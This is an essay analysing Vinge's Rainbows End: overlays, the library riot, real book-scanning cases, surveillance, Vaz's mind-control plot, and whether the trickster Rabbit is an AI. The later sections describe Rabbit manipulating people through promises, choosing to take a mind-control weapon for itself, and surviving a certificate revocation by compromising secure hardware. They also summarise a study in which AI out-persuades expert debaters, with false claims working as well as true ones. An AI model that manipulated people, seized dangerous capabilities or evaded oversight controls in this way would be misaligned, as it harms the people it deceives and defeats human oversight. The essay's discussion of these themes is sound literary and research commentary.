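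A belief circle has a lot of competition. When Robert asks his wearable for public overlays, it offers about two hundred thousand for his part of San Diego County. An overlay matters only if many people choose it, and a large budget does not guarantee that. A year before the novel begins, nobody had heard of Scooch-a-mout, a world of monsters and spirits that volunteers built from folk tales and some quietly stolen characters. Now it is bigger than some commercial brands at the Pyramid Hill amusement park, and it has hurt the launch of the latest *Cretaceous Returns*. Miri Gu thinks the imagery is poor and has no creative centre, which may be why small children like it best. The lack of a centre may also have helped it grow, since volunteers can add monsters without anyone's approval.

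The Hacek circle has better connections. UCSD's chief librarian is a leading member of the local group, and she would like to use penalties from the stories to punish people who break library rules. The estate of Theodor Geisel (Dr. Seuss), after whom the library is named, has refused to agree to the makeover.

*Vernor Vinge's Rainbows End Predicts Shotgun Meme Sequencing* interprets the novel as being about how whoever controls a society's fantasies also controls the society. That seems too strong for most of the overlays in San Diego, which a user can turn off with a shrug, but it is closer to the truth inside the library. Robert tries to get back to plain reality there, first with the usual gesture and then by tapping in the command, but neither works. Tommie tells him that he will have to take out his contact lenses or declare an emergency. Everyone around Robert who is wearing a computer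 now sees him in the dark armour of a Knight Guardian.

Robert can switch off the images by closing his eyes. When he does this on a staircase where the whole room seems to tip sideways, he finds that he is only going round a corner. But closing his eyes doesn't help when the floor really moves. After an earthquake wrecked much of the campus, engineers fitted the old library with motors that counteract shaking. On his first visit, Robert noticed a crack in a wall with a label that seemed to allow 1.2 millimetres of movement. The staff have now programmed the motors to stage fake earthquakes. One is supposed to happen when a reader opens a book of knowledge that mankind was not meant to have, but Carlos thinks they happen at random. Robert falls against a wall as heavy books shift on the shelves around him, and Blount says afterwards that they could have been killed.

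By then the overlay can do more than change what people see. Its makers have hidden props beneath the images and can shake the building, and the crowd inside behaves as if the place were real. At Pyramid Hill, the furry creatures that beg children to pick them up are robots with real weight, and the park sells many of them.

### The night of the battle

Scooch-a-mout's followers come to take the library from Hacek's, and the two sides fight over which imagery everyone there will see. Rabbit helps stage the fight, which draws attention away from the break-in. Stewart Brand lists some of the combatants in his review for MIT Technology Review. Dangerous Knowledge and the Librarians Militant fight for Hacek's side, and the Greater Scooch-a-mout and a figure called Mind Sum oppose them. The battle takes place in front of the real library while millions watch online.

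Those millions put a heavy load on the network, and in a passage that Brand quotes, it starts to fail. Messages arrive late, and some parts of the network seem to lose contact with others. The system shows stored images of whole blocks of the audience in place of live ones. Then the certificates fail, followed by the localizers. Huynh, who is there, sees holes open in the fantasy as "splotches of plain reality grew around him."

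The scene is no safer after the overlays fail, because the people and the building are still there. Campus Technology's *We Had to Destroy the Library in Order To Save It* (2007) recounts that the library more or less walks, using the earthquake motors that were supposed to hold it still. The staff had already used software to make those motors produce fake earthquakes, but nobody seems to have considered what else software could make them do.

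Neither Huertas nor the protesters get what they wanted. According to Campus Technology, the books and the Librareome Project are both destroyed. The belief circles do better, since they end up running the library together. Blount had wanted to save the paper books, but what survives is a version of what he had called a betrayal.

### Google and the borrowed books

Google announced its own library-scanning project in December 2004, while Vinge was still working on the novel. It borrowed books from university libraries, photographed the pages and returned the books. The University of California joined the project in August 2006, three months after *Rainbows End* came out.

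Brand thought that Vinge both praised and satirised Google's project. He sympathised with the aim of making the whole written past as searchable as anything born digital, and regretted only that the fictional scanners destroy the books, adding in brackets that "The real Google is more careful." Google had reason to be careful, since it didn't own the books. But Vinge satirises Google less than the latecomer who follows it. In the novel, Google finished its scanning years before, and the shredders belong to this latecomer, who wants the same books faster and in a more profitable form.

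Authors sued over the scanning, but American appeals courts ruled in 2014 and 2015 that it was fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Google let people search the full text but showed only short snippets, so nobody could use the search tool to read a whole book.

### Anthropic's purchased books

The closest real counterpart to the Librareome came nearly two decades after the novel. *Order on Fair Use* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, describes what happened. In February 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey wrote to some major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of printed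 books, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed the pages, scanned them and threw the paper away.

Cutting up a book this way keeps the pages whole, so software doesn't have to match torn edges as it does after shredding. The books were also bought in the ordinary way, whereas Huertas empties a university library's shelves.

Before it bought any books, Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from three online collections. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued in August 2024. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025, before any trial, and treated the purchased and pirated copies differently.

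Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully scan the books it had bought. The authors argued that digitizing print was itself an infringement, and that they might have charged more for a digital copy. Alsup accepted that they might have, but said that copyright did not entitle them to the extra money. Destroying the paper helped Anthropic's case because it left the company with only one copy of each book it had paid for. The digital copy was easier to store and search, and Anthropic did not share it outside the company. Alsup found the scanning even more clearly acceptable than Google's, which had increased the number of copies.

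Alsup ruled differently on the pirated books. Anthropic argued that it needed them to train its models. Alsup answered that it had used them to build a permanent library, and had kept copies even after deciding never to train on them. He found that this was not fair use, and that buying the same titles later did not change that. He also doubted that anyone could justify pirating a book that was for sale, though he did not base his decision on that point.

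Alsup ruled separately that training the models was fair use. He called it "exceedingly transformative" and noted that the authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) described the ruling as a win for the AI industry, but reported that the piracy claims would move toward trial. No trial took place, because Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book.

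Huertas treats authors better in one respect, because his software pays them royalties. Anthropic bought many of its books second-hand, and authors earn nothing from those sales. Vinge's students can search and read the shredded books, and after six months so can everyone else. Anthropic's customers can question a model trained on the scanned books, but they cannot read the books themselves. Letting them do so would have removed one of Alsup's main reasons for allowing the scans.

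## Cheap weapons, surveillance and mind control

Better access to knowledge helps students, but it also helps people who want to do harm. In *Rainbows End*, the kinds of tools that let schoolchildren trace an epidemic could also help someone start one. This problem drives the spy plot. Governments respond by watching people through the machines they own. Alfred Vaz, the Indian intelligence officer behind the secret weapon, wants to go further and control what people think.

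### How mass killing became cheap

After the meeting with Rabbit in chapter 1, Vaz goes up to Montjuïc, the old fortress above Barcelona. The cannon there are real, though nobody ever fired them at an enemy, and tourists can pay to touch them. Vaz likes the fortress because it dates from a time when new weapons took decades to arrive. He stands at the wall above the harbour and thinks through what has happened since.

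In the twentieth century only a couple of countries could have destroyed the world, and Vaz believes humanity survived mostly by luck. Around 2000, dozens of countries were acquiring that power. By then the great powers had become more sensible, and they dealt with the few reckless governments, sometimes by methods that left the land radioactive. In the 2010s, regional and racial hate groups gained the means of mass killing. Many had real grievances, which governments settled with some secret help from Vaz. Now cults and small criminal gangs can afford such weapons. Vaz can think of a dozen lines of research that might eventually let anyone having a "bad hair day" destroy the world.

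The old remedies were threats and negotiation. Governments can threaten another government because it has territory to lose, and they can negotiate with a movement that wants a grievance addressed. Neither approach is much use against a cult that wants everybody dead.

One such cult, New Sunrise, caused the plague that the European Center for Defense Against Disease stopped in 2017. Its members had rebuilt a very large virus to counter almost every defence. The attack was Europe's second-worst terrorist attack that decade. In chapter 3 Robert Gu reads that American troops in Paraguay have found nuclear weapons under an orphanage. His son Bob was there, and comes home in chapter 7 feeling that he has seen "the abyss". Vaz, looking down at Barcelona's container port, reflects that modern security works most of the time. Many people are reassured that the world has not lost a city for more than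 five years.

Vaz puts only part of the blame on wicked people. He thinks rulers discovered late in the twentieth century that a country succeeds by having as many educated people as possible and giving them "credible freedom". Hundreds of millions of inventive people produce cures for Alzheimer's and, without meaning to, new ways to kill. He calls this a Red Queen's race, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run as fast as she can to stay where she is. A government could slow the race by educating fewer people or restricting what they study, but the country would then become poorer and lose many of the cures.

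### Police in the hardware

Vinge spoke about surveillance at a 1996 conference on computers, freedom and privacy, years before the novel came out. He returned to the subject in April 2005 in slides for a talk to USENIX, an association for people who build and run computer systems. Vinge (2005) sketched four possible futures. Three differed in whether the growth in computer power collapsed, levelled off or continued to the singularity. He saw nothing mysterious about the fourth, "ubiquitous law enforcement", which required only a few more years of better hardware and some "spectacular (and malignant)" improvements in software.

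Vinge told the audience that ubiquitous law enforcement was a major part of the background of the novel he was finishing. He was using it "to make plausible the success of the secret police against the hackers", and he added a smiley. Cyberpunk readers were used to hackers outwitting the authorities, so he needed a reason for the authorities to win.

In the novel, the reason is that the Department of Homeland Security has its own logic in every piece of hardware, on the trusted layer that owners cannot alter. In chapter 4, before Juan Orozco climbs a tree to knock down the county's network node, Jerry Radner assures him that Homeland Security won't notice. Juan knows it almost certainly will, but won't care. The department's motto is "See All, Know All", and it is notorious for not sharing what it learns with the ordinary police. Juan is more worried about the sheriff, so he checks the record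 of local arrests. Most were for enhancement drugs, and there have been no arrests nearby for several weeks.

Vinge does not explain why the department ignores petty crime, but it has a good reason to. If it reported every trespasser, teenagers in San Diego would have a motive to evade it. Juan hardly thinks about the department because it leaves trespassers alone.

The older characters are more aware of what has changed. In chapter 12, Tommie Parker tells Carlos Rivera that he would once have hidden his own cameras on the library's lower floors and pasted pictures of burning books over the university's press releases. When Carlos agrees that this would be difficult now, Tommie answers that it would also take courage, and that people have traded freedom for security.

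The system works only if everyone uses monitored hardware, because a gang that made its own chips could leave out the department's logic. Vinge never spells this out in the early chapters, but Robert reads that the Americans in Paraguay are helping the local police close "moonshine fabs", presumably illegal chip factories. Quiet monitoring in San Diego therefore seems to require soldiers in Paraguay. Bob's analysts also worry about illegal computer imports on the night of the library riot.

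Putting the same logic in everything creates another danger, which Vinge described to the USENIX audience. He feared that semiconductors were becoming a single point of failure for civilisation, because people were building them into almost every product and some of the parts were identical. He thought software alone would not bring everything down as long as people used many different kinds. He also suggested encouraging hobbyists who could still build things without chips. Putting a police force inside every chip requires the uniformity he warned against, which is why Vaz is so frightened in chapter 9 when he thinks Rabbit has broken the hardware's security.

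### The Friends of Privacy

People who object to this surveillance cannot get rid of the sensors, but they can spread false information. The Friends of Privacy, who call themselves a "vandal charity", fill the network with lies about people so that nobody can be sure what is true.

Robert runs into the Friends' work in chapter 3, when he searches for his former wife, Lena. He finds plenty about her career as a doctor and a report of her death two years earlier. The details contradict one another, and only some match what Bob has told him. He blames the Friends and thinks of them as villains. Much later he discovers that Lena is alive. Whoever planted the false records was hiding her from Robert, who had mistreated her for years.

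Lying works better than deleting because a fact may exist in thousands of copies. Anyone who wants to erase it has to find them all, while a liar only has to add false versions. Suppose every fact about a person, including their address, has nine believable false versions. A stranger can still find the real address, but if they cannot tell the versions apart, they have a one-in-ten chance of picking it and a one-in-100,000 chance of getting five separate facts right.

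These odds improve if the searcher can check the claims against something more reliable. Ms. Chumlig teaches her pupils ways to see through the Friends' lies, and in chapter 7 Robert plans to use them to find out about Lena's last years. Homeland Security has less need of such methods because it can take information from the hardware itself instead of relying on what people have posted. The Friends therefore protect people from nosy neighbours and former husbands much better than from the state.

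Governments in the novel also spread many lies. After Günberk Braun discovers the weapon test, he has to feed misinformation to both the culprits and the amateurs who follow security matters. Keiko Mitsuri, who has saved millions of lives by stopping cults, hides her work behind planted stories. Barcelona has laws against snooping by the public and the police, but Rabbit points out that they do not bind the EU Intelligence Board. An honest citizen who wants to know what such people are doing has to search through falsehoods from every side.

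### The nougat test

Stewart Brand observed in MIT Technology Review that obsessive hobbyists do competent surveillance in the novel. The prologue shows that both hobbyists and professionals can look at a weapon without recognizing it.

The epidemic that the Algiers schoolchildren announce on 23 July is almost harmless. A journalist in Seattle identifies the cause as a Pseudomimivirus, the kind of virus that New Sunrise had turned into a plague. The Center explains that weakened strains still circulate around the world, that it reported another one five days earlier, and that they rarely cause even a sniffle. It blames its silence about the latest strain on an error in its public website. Only this last claim is false. The error was in the Center's internal alarm system, so its specialists didn't know about the strain until the amateurs told them.

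European intelligence sends Braun to reorganise the Center. He plans six months of surprise drills in which the staff must investigate far-fetched threats. Less than two months later, on 20 September, Greece plays Pakistan at football in Lahore. The stadium has old-fashioned advertising that looks the same to everyone. A thirty-second advertisement for honeyed nougats runs at half-time, and three minutes after it, sales jump. The extra business repays the sponsor a hundred times over. Millions of people discuss this all afternoon and search the film for hidden messages. They find none and decide it was a coincidence.

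On a whim, Braun makes the nougats the subject of his next drill, and the staff spend two days working through their thousand conjectures. They first show the nougat advertisement to small groups of people, and it has no effect. They then try everything else the crowd saw at half-time. A brief advertisement for a dating service, set against a distracting pattern of crossing lines, makes a few viewers want nougat.

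The staff then look for what those few viewers have in common by showing the dating advertisement to special groups. People with antibodies to the 23 July virus respond no more than anyone else, but people who caught the 18 July virus, which the Center had reported correctly, crave nougat when they see it.

The comparison between the two viruses shows that only one strain causes the craving, so somebody probably designed that strain. If any Pseudomimivirus had the same effect, the craving might be an odd side effect of a common infection. The infection prepares a person's brain, and the image then sets off the craving. Neither has a noticeable effect alone, so the connection is very hard to find. If 2 percent of the population had caught the virus, for instance, an ordinary test group of fifty would contain one infected person on average, and the researchers would see only one person craving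 nougat.

Whoever ran the test also used the nougat advertisement as a decoy. Anyone who noticed the jump in sales would study the advertisement, as millions of people did.

Braun finds all this partly by luck. He has his job at the Center only because of the fuss over a different, harmless virus, and he chooses the nougats on a whim. He first concludes that he has found a new way to deliver disease. An attacker could infect a population slowly, without symptoms, and later blind or kill one person with an email or billions with a broadcast, leaving doctors no time to respond.

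Braun's analysts then work out that the nougats matter too. The designers needed only some simple symptom to test a remote trigger, but they produced a craving for one particular sweet. They must have known in advance which sweet it would be, because they had the decoy ready. They could apparently choose what their victims would want, which is why Braun comes to fear YGBM, or mind control.

### The delivery problem

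By the time of the novel, scholars have studied irresistible persuasion for more than a century. Scientists have considered it a realistic goal for thirty years, and for the last ten they have achieved some version of it under controlled conditions. But only the Chinese army has tried it on a large scale, in Myanmar. In chapter 10, Miri Gu remembers asking her father about this for a school project. He told her that the Chinese had drugs that, in the laboratory, made people very easy to persuade, but that they spent half their budget on using them in the field and achieved less than a good propaganda campaign would have.

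Bob called this the delivery problem. He said that people have evolved over a million years to resist suggestion, and that there was no magic way around that. Vaz has found a way around it, because a virus that causes no symptoms can spread the biological change. An image can then reach everyone who carries it, with no need for argument.

He expects to need about another year to progress from inducing cravings to inducing more complicated thoughts. At first he would be able to reliably control the people around him. He would then spread a new infection through whole populations and arrange a few broadcasts that everyone would watch. He thinks the world would then be "under adult supervision" for the first time.

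### Vaz's case for mind control

Vaz has spent almost seventy years in covert operations, many of them successful, and has concluded that such work cannot succeed forever. He does not want the weapon for money or for India, and he knows his government would probably consider him a traitor if it found out.

His argument is stronger than he makes it sound. Suppose a million people have the means to destroy civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year. That gives an average of one attempt a year. If the police stop 99 attempts out of 100, there is still about a 63 percent chance that one will succeed within a century. To bring that chance below 10 percent, they have to stop about 999 out of 1,000. If the weapons then become cheap enough for ten million people, the police have to cut the share of attempts they miss to a tenth of what it was just to keep the risk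 the same.

Surveillance and raids are meant to keep weapons away from people who would use them, which becomes harder as weapons get cheaper. Removing the wish to use them would work however cheap weapons became. Vaz thinks it would also let people keep inventing things, since nobody would have to restrict what they learned. A defender of Vaz could add that he cannot ask the public for permission, because every cult would learn from a public debate that the method works.

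An obvious objection to Vaz's plan is that people have a right to their own minds. Vinge's narrator partly answers this by remarking that weak, social forms of YGBM have driven all of human history. Preachers, advertisers and governments already shape what people want, mostly without asking. Vaz could say that he would do it once, carefully, to keep everyone alive. Braun fears that YGBM could end all striving for good against evil, but Vaz thinks Braun has this exactly backwards.

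### What the plan does to people

Vaz tells no one in Barcelona what he is doing, so nobody there can argue with him. Vinge instead makes the case against him through the plot.

Vaz fears that a world-killing weapon will fall into the wrong hands, yet he has made one himself and hidden it in a foreign laboratory complex that serves researchers from all over the world. By chapter 9 his virus is sturdier than Braun realises. Vaz can already use it to cause devastating psychosis and can tailor it to particular victims. He admits to himself that if he had wanted mass terror, he would have won by now.

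Vaz's choice of target is worse. Rabbit, who doesn't know what Vaz has hidden in the laboratories, tells him that Alice Gu is training to inspect their security. Vaz realizes that she would find his project. He also knows that she is on his side and has done more than almost anyone to keep the world safe. He is sad that he must harm her, but his staff are already planning a virus to exploit what just-in-time training has done to her mind. The virus causes her breakdown on the night of the riot. Vaz had wanted the technology to be in the right hands, but almost his first use of it after the nougats is to disable a colleague who might catch him.

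Secrecy also makes Vaz less competent. He has to deceive Braun, Mitsuri and most of his own agency, and he shuts down much of his research while Braun watches the laboratories. To hide the project, he helps Rabbit, an unknown agent, break into one of the most dangerous places in the world. He is sure that he can manage Rabbit, whom he considers an egotistical fool. But Mitsuri asks what will happen if Rabbit turns out to be much more capable than they think, and insists on plans to stop him. Soon afterwards, Rabbit appears in Vaz's office.

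These are ordinary mistakes, and colleagues who knew the whole plan might have caught them. Once YGBM worked, though, there might be nobody who could tell Vaz he was wrong, because he could make them believe he was right. He would also lose people like the schoolchildren who contradicted an official agency, and like Braun, who kept asking about the nougats after others had sensibly stopped.

Even so, if the weapons keep getting cheaper, Braun and Mitsuri can offer only better versions of what they already do, and a single failure could still be fatal. Vinge shows that Vaz's plan for mind control is dangerous, but he doesn't show that the threat Vaz wants to stop will go away.

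### Persuasion by conversation

YGBM is still fiction, but researchers have measured how well AI systems persuade people in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 7,000 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters.

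The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent two long sessions practising against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were poor at telling which persuaders were making things up.

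In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21. The researchers warn that such systems could give a great deal of influence to the companies that build them, because those companies could decide which positions their models argue for. This raises a milder version of the question of who should be trusted with mind control.

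However, a conversation is very different from a biological compulsion. The people in these experiments had agreed to take part, knew what the subject was, and could answer back, check a claim or leave. The football crowd did not know that anyone was trying to influence them, and the pattern behind the dating advertisement gave them no reason to want nougat. Of the people who began by opposing the position the AI argued for, 48 percent ended up supporting it and the other 52 percent did not.

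The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. Vaz wants to change the whole world with a few broadcasts. With a tool like this, he would have to keep everyone talking for a quarter of an hour at a time and repeat the conversations as the effect faded.

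## What Rabbit does and what it might be

Vaz is building a technology that would make people want what he chooses. Rabbit, the fixer he hires to protect it, gets much of the same effect by finding out what people already want and offering it. In *Rainbows End* this works on a poet, a librarian, a former dean and officers from three intelligence services. None of them learns who or what Rabbit is, and Vinge doesn't tell the reader.

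### The interview in Barcelona

In chapter 1, Rabbit hops onto the officers' café table, tips its top hat and pours itself a drop or two of tea. It claims it can solve any problem, "political, military, scientific, artistic, or amorous", for a client who meets its terms. Vaz has heard others brag like this, but Rabbit has certificates that are hard to get, and reputable people have vouched for it.

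While Rabbit talks, European intelligence sends the officers its estimates: a 75 percent probability that the mind behind the image is in North America, 65 percent that Rabbit is not sharing the full picture with anyone else, and 95 percent that it is not a tool of China or the United States. Vaz's own agency is even more confident. The officers find this reassuring, but if the three estimates are independent, the chance that all are right is only about 46 percent. The first also depends on Rabbit having a mind in one place. After Rabbit leaves, the European, Japanese and Indian agencies all report that they still cannot identify Rabbit.

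Rabbit is quick, but the officers can fool it. When they ask for control of a big biology laboratory, it narrows the target to Wuhan or Southern California almost at once. It also notices that Vaz is hiding a Colombian accent and picks up false clues about where Mitsuri comes from. The officers wanted it to notice these things, and they believe it now takes them for South American drug lords.

Braun bets that Rabbit is fourteen years old and desperate to show off. Vaz answers that Rabbit has managed projects almost as complex as this one. Braun objects that those were research projects. He says Rabbit may be a good "weaver of geniuses", but they need somebody who can run an operation.

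### What Rabbit promises people

Robert Gu knows Rabbit as the Mysterious Stranger, who often borrows the image of the graduate student Zulfikar Sharif and gives it green skin. In chapter 35, Sharif tells Robert that at least two others used to take over his image, leaving him a bystander halfway through his own interview questions. One of these others was Robert's granddaughter, Miri, who calls Rabbit Mr. Smart-Aleck. She says that she, Rabbit and the real Sharif were sometimes mixed together, and she isn't sure how much of "Sharif" was her. Sharif came to treasure the interruptions because the others asked questions he would never have thought of.

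Robert helped with the break-in and betrayed his family in exchange for a promise that he would get his poetry back. He helped set up the attack on his daughter-in-law, Alice, by using a small robot in the front bathroom of his son's house. He didn't know it would hurt her. The investigators have pictures of the robot but still can't work out exactly what it did.

The plotters only start to compare notes in chapter 26, while carrying Tommie Parker through the tunnels toward an exit after a robot has wrecked his pacemaker. Carlos Rivera, the librarian, admits that he wanted something too. Winston Blount, the former dean, refuses to say what Rabbit promised him. Tommie seems to have had no bargain with Rabbit, who only had to let him believe he was as good an engineer as he used to be. Tommie is crushed to learn otherwise.

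Rabbit needed to understand these men, but it did not need to be superhuman to do that. Blount guesses Robert's secret without any help. He has noticed that Robert can no longer tell what will hurt people most, and he reasons that Robert must have lost his gift for poetry too.

### Rabbit's side of the riot

On the night of the library riot, Rabbit's image sits near Vaz in a campus building, eating carrots. The officers look at a chart of the tasks that depend on Rabbit. The riot has a hundred, all critical, but the laboratories have only about a dozen, and those are going well, so Vaz unplugs the optical fibre that connects Rabbit to the laboratories. The image freezes. When Rabbit speaks again, its face and voice are almost blank, and Vaz decides that Rabbit had never imagined anyone could surprise it. Then a series of expressions crosses its face, ending in a long-suffering sigh. Either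 a startled person who had stopped working the puppet's controls or a program that has to choose its expressions might produce this effect.

In chapter 25 Vinge finally writes from Rabbit's point of view. Rabbit thinks it has grown over the past twelve weeks. It is secretly behind the Scooch-a-mout belief circle, though it has been playing both sides in the battle. Now something else has taken over Dangerous Knowledge, the champion of the Hacek side, and is performing so well that Rabbit thinks it may have met its equal. Rabbit wonders whether the riot created this newcomer or only brought it to Rabbit's attention. Vinge doesn't identify the newcomer.

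To get back into the laboratories, Rabbit adjusts a thousand affiliances and listens to a million conversations without intending to review them consciously. These lead it through the private lives of Vaz's analysts and into his military network. There it sees that the data going out to Braun and Mitsuri does not match what is in the laboratories. It realises that Vaz is hiding something from his own allies, rather than looking for anything. Braun's teams of analysts have worked on the case for months without seeing this.

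Rabbit can't follow the biology. It suspects mind control, and thinks it has to sleep on a hard problem and wait for an intuitive answer in the morning. It spends about two seconds considering whether to call Homeland Security, then decides that Vaz's power would be "glorious fun" in its own hands.

Rabbit has no hands, so it needs Robert and his friends. Just before Miri disconnects Tommie's laptop, Rabbit sends Robert a document on how to survive the next thirty minutes. The document contains maps, instructions for defeating Vaz, advice that may help after an arrest, and an appendix on why Scooch-a-mout should be the library's lord and mascot. Robert, who used to teach writing, notices its perfect spelling, mismatched headings and clumsy grammar. It reads to him as though a gang of barely literate people had written it in a hurry.

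### The revocation

Braun has discovered that all of Rabbit's operations depend, through billions of untraceable paths, on one top-level certificate authority, Credit Suisse. In chapter 27, when he learns that Rabbit is inside the network and has two people heading for Vaz's part of the laboratories, he gets Credit Suisse to revoke its certificates worldwide.

Revocations are routine in the novel, with thousands every hour even on a slow day. Perhaps once a year, a large company's failure sets off a serious cascade. But no top-level authority has ever revoked everything before, and Credit Suisse is one of the ten largest. Trains and aircraft across Europe all stop safely, and systems record a billion failures. The decision ends Braun's career.

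Before the attack, Vinge describes its expected effect. Rabbit will probably lose access to even its most personal files and keep only what it holds in its "natural mind". If it is an AI, nothing will be left. All computing in this world runs on the Secure Hardware Environment, which requires certificates even for moving data between the parts of one processor. A program that loses every certificate may therefore be unable to run, though a person could still think.

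Rabbit is surprised by how much of itself depended on Credit Suisse, but it doesn't disappear at once. Its other, less useful certificate authorities can keep it going for a few minutes, and its legal software appeals the worst revocations.

Rabbit meets Robert and Miri beside cabinets of fruit flies, which it believes are Vaz's research animals. By now its version of Sharif has an inhumanly wide smile and is starting to look like a rabbit. Containers of flies roll through its body, and it takes half a second to notice and jump out of the way. It says it may do an impression of the Wicked Witch of the West dying as it leaves. Then it tells Robert to drop the containers onto a lower tray, which it says leads to an incinerator. Miri's saved map shows that the tray leads to a launcher. Rabbit takes two seconds to respond, then tells her it hates her. It threatens to expose Vaz, stops moving,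 faintly says "help", and vanishes.

Vaz has fooled Rabbit, too. The flies are a decoy, and his real animals are mice in another part of the laboratory. Rabbit might have worked this out if it had had a night to think, so the mistake doesn't prove that the revocation had made it stupid.

Outside, the robot that plays the Greater Scooch-a-mout stops getting updates, and nobody on the night crew knows who has been controlling it. As the network collapses and the library starts to fall, the robot pushes against a pillar to hold it up. Somebody has switched off its safety limits, and its motors run in an almost musical rhythm. By then, the officers' analysts have apparently agreed that Rabbit is gone. Vinge never reveals who was using the robot to try to save the pillar.

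### Signs of survival

American investigators find only rumours of Rabbit and unreadable scraps of stored data. In chapter 33, Robert's son, Bob, reflects that Rabbit had compromised the Secure Hardware Environment. Vaz had feared this after Rabbit's visit to Mumbai, but his analysts had ruled it out. Some planning inside the American military had also served Rabbit without anyone realising.

A sign of this appeared during the attack, when Bob lost contact with 5 percent of his original threat analysts. All were supposed to belong to American intelligence, so a Swiss bank's certificates should not have affected them. Bob considers whether the enemy had been part of his own staff, but another analyst objects that a lost connection does not make someone a traitor.

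Robert is fairly sure that Rabbit is finished until he visits Carlos in the epilogue. The treatment that freed Carlos from his language seizures came from research groups in Turkey and Indonesia. It doesn't help most patients, but Carlos has the right genes for it, and a group called Yellow Ribbons contacted him. Rabbit has sent no message claiming credit. In a few weeks, Carlos has also made agreements for the library that should have taken a year, and he thinks somebody is helping him.

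The cure is weaker evidence than it seems. Carlos has gone more than six weeks without a seizure, and the riot was only two months ago, so the medical research must have started well before the revocation. While it was still intact, Rabbit could have arranged for someone to contact him, and the people involved would have carried on without it. The agreements are stronger evidence because Carlos made them after the riot. But the riot also brought the library a lot of money and publicity, which would make anyone easier to negotiate with.

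Blount's case is just as unclear. The university has taken him back as a junior administrative assistant in his old division, under a dean he reportedly never got on with. Robert sees this as proof that nothing will come of Rabbit's promises. But that job now has no limit on promotion, so if Blount asked for his old position back, this might be the first step towards it. Carlos suggests that Rabbit may not be able to perform all its miracles at once. By the end Robert wonders whether the Stranger was, or had become, a "trickster god."

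### An artificial intelligence

A reviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books calls Rabbit "an emergent artificial intelligence". In MIT Technology Review, Stewart Brand instead asks whether Rabbit is an AI and what that would mean. He calls it the novel's hidden hero, whose power is matched by its juvenile humour.

Rabbit's own thoughts in chapter 25 best support this reading, because nobody is watching it and it has no reason to pretend. It thinks some of its helpers are as capable as a human could ever be, and compares itself with "lesser beings". It is sure that the riot is better than sex could ever be, which suggests that it has never experienced sex. Vinge also writes that its grin spreads across its "concept of face".

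All of this would also fit Braun's conceited fourteen-year-old, who may know as little about sex as Rabbit does. It would also be a little odd for an AI to have gut feelings and need to sleep on hard problems, though a program might describe a slow calculation that way.

The revocation should kill Rabbit only if it is an AI, but its last minutes don't clearly show whether it is one. Its image freezes and its replies come late, as they would if a human operator had a failing connection. Its cry for help is harder to square with a human operator, since a person who had lost all their files would be furious but not dying. The cry may also be an act, because Rabbit had been moaning and spinning in a mock death scene only moments earlier.

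If Rabbit is still alive in the epilogue, either it has a natural mind or Braun did not cut off everything it was running on. The second is quite possible, since Rabbit had other authorities and would only have needed one copy of itself on hardware they covered.

### A mind made of subcontractors

Justin Alexander proposed a more specific theory on his website, The Alexandrian. He thinks Rabbit is an AI that arose spontaneously from the novel's system of subcontracting. In his theory, this is why the revocation does so much damage: "it's literally killing his brain." He connects Rabbit with the second of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, in which a large computer network and its users wake up together. He calls this a gut feeling that came to him late in the book, and says he would need to read the book again.

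The theory fits affiliances well. Juan Orozco doesn't know what his errand is for, much as a single nerve cell helps produce thoughts it can't understand. If enough affiliances passed questions and answers to one another, the whole system might develop purposes that no member had. Revoking the certificates would cut the connections between the people without harming any of them.

This would also explain several odd details. When Rabbit needs an idea, it listens to its "inner self", which might be thousands of people talking. It might have to sleep on hard questions because its helpers need a night to work on them. Its document would read like the work of a gang because a gang wrote it. Rabbit did not realise how much it depended on Credit Suisse, just as people don't know where their own nerve cells are. While they are hunting for Vaz's animals, Miri tells Robert that she thinks Rabbit is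 "nothing without us."

Scooch-a-mout would also suit such a mind, since it has no creative centre and its contributors come from all over the world, even the failed states. If a large enough crowd of collaborators can wake up, the riot could have woken a second mind, which would explain Rabbit's new friend on the other side.

But the revocation is weaker evidence for this theory than Alexander suggests. It would also kill an AI that engineers had written on purpose, or ruin a human with thousands of people working for him. A human employer might also hand a rushed document to a dozen subcontractors, and would certainly talk about intuition.

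Alexander also argues from Vinge's earlier fiction. He finds the other three routes there, the first and third in "True Names" and all three in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Vinge might well have wanted to try the one he had left unexplored. Bertie Todd, the friend in "Fast Times at Fairmont High" who may not be human, shows that Vinge had been interested in something similar since 2001. Bertie is a good reason to suspect that Rabbit isn't human either, but he could equally be a program that somebody wrote.

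The two kinds of AI would differ most in how they recovered. A program would need a surviving copy, while a mind made of people's working arrangements could perhaps grow back as they renewed their certificates and returned to their jobs, though it might not remember being Rabbit. Carlos could still get his cure, because the people looking for it would not need to know who first asked for it.

### A person behind the mask

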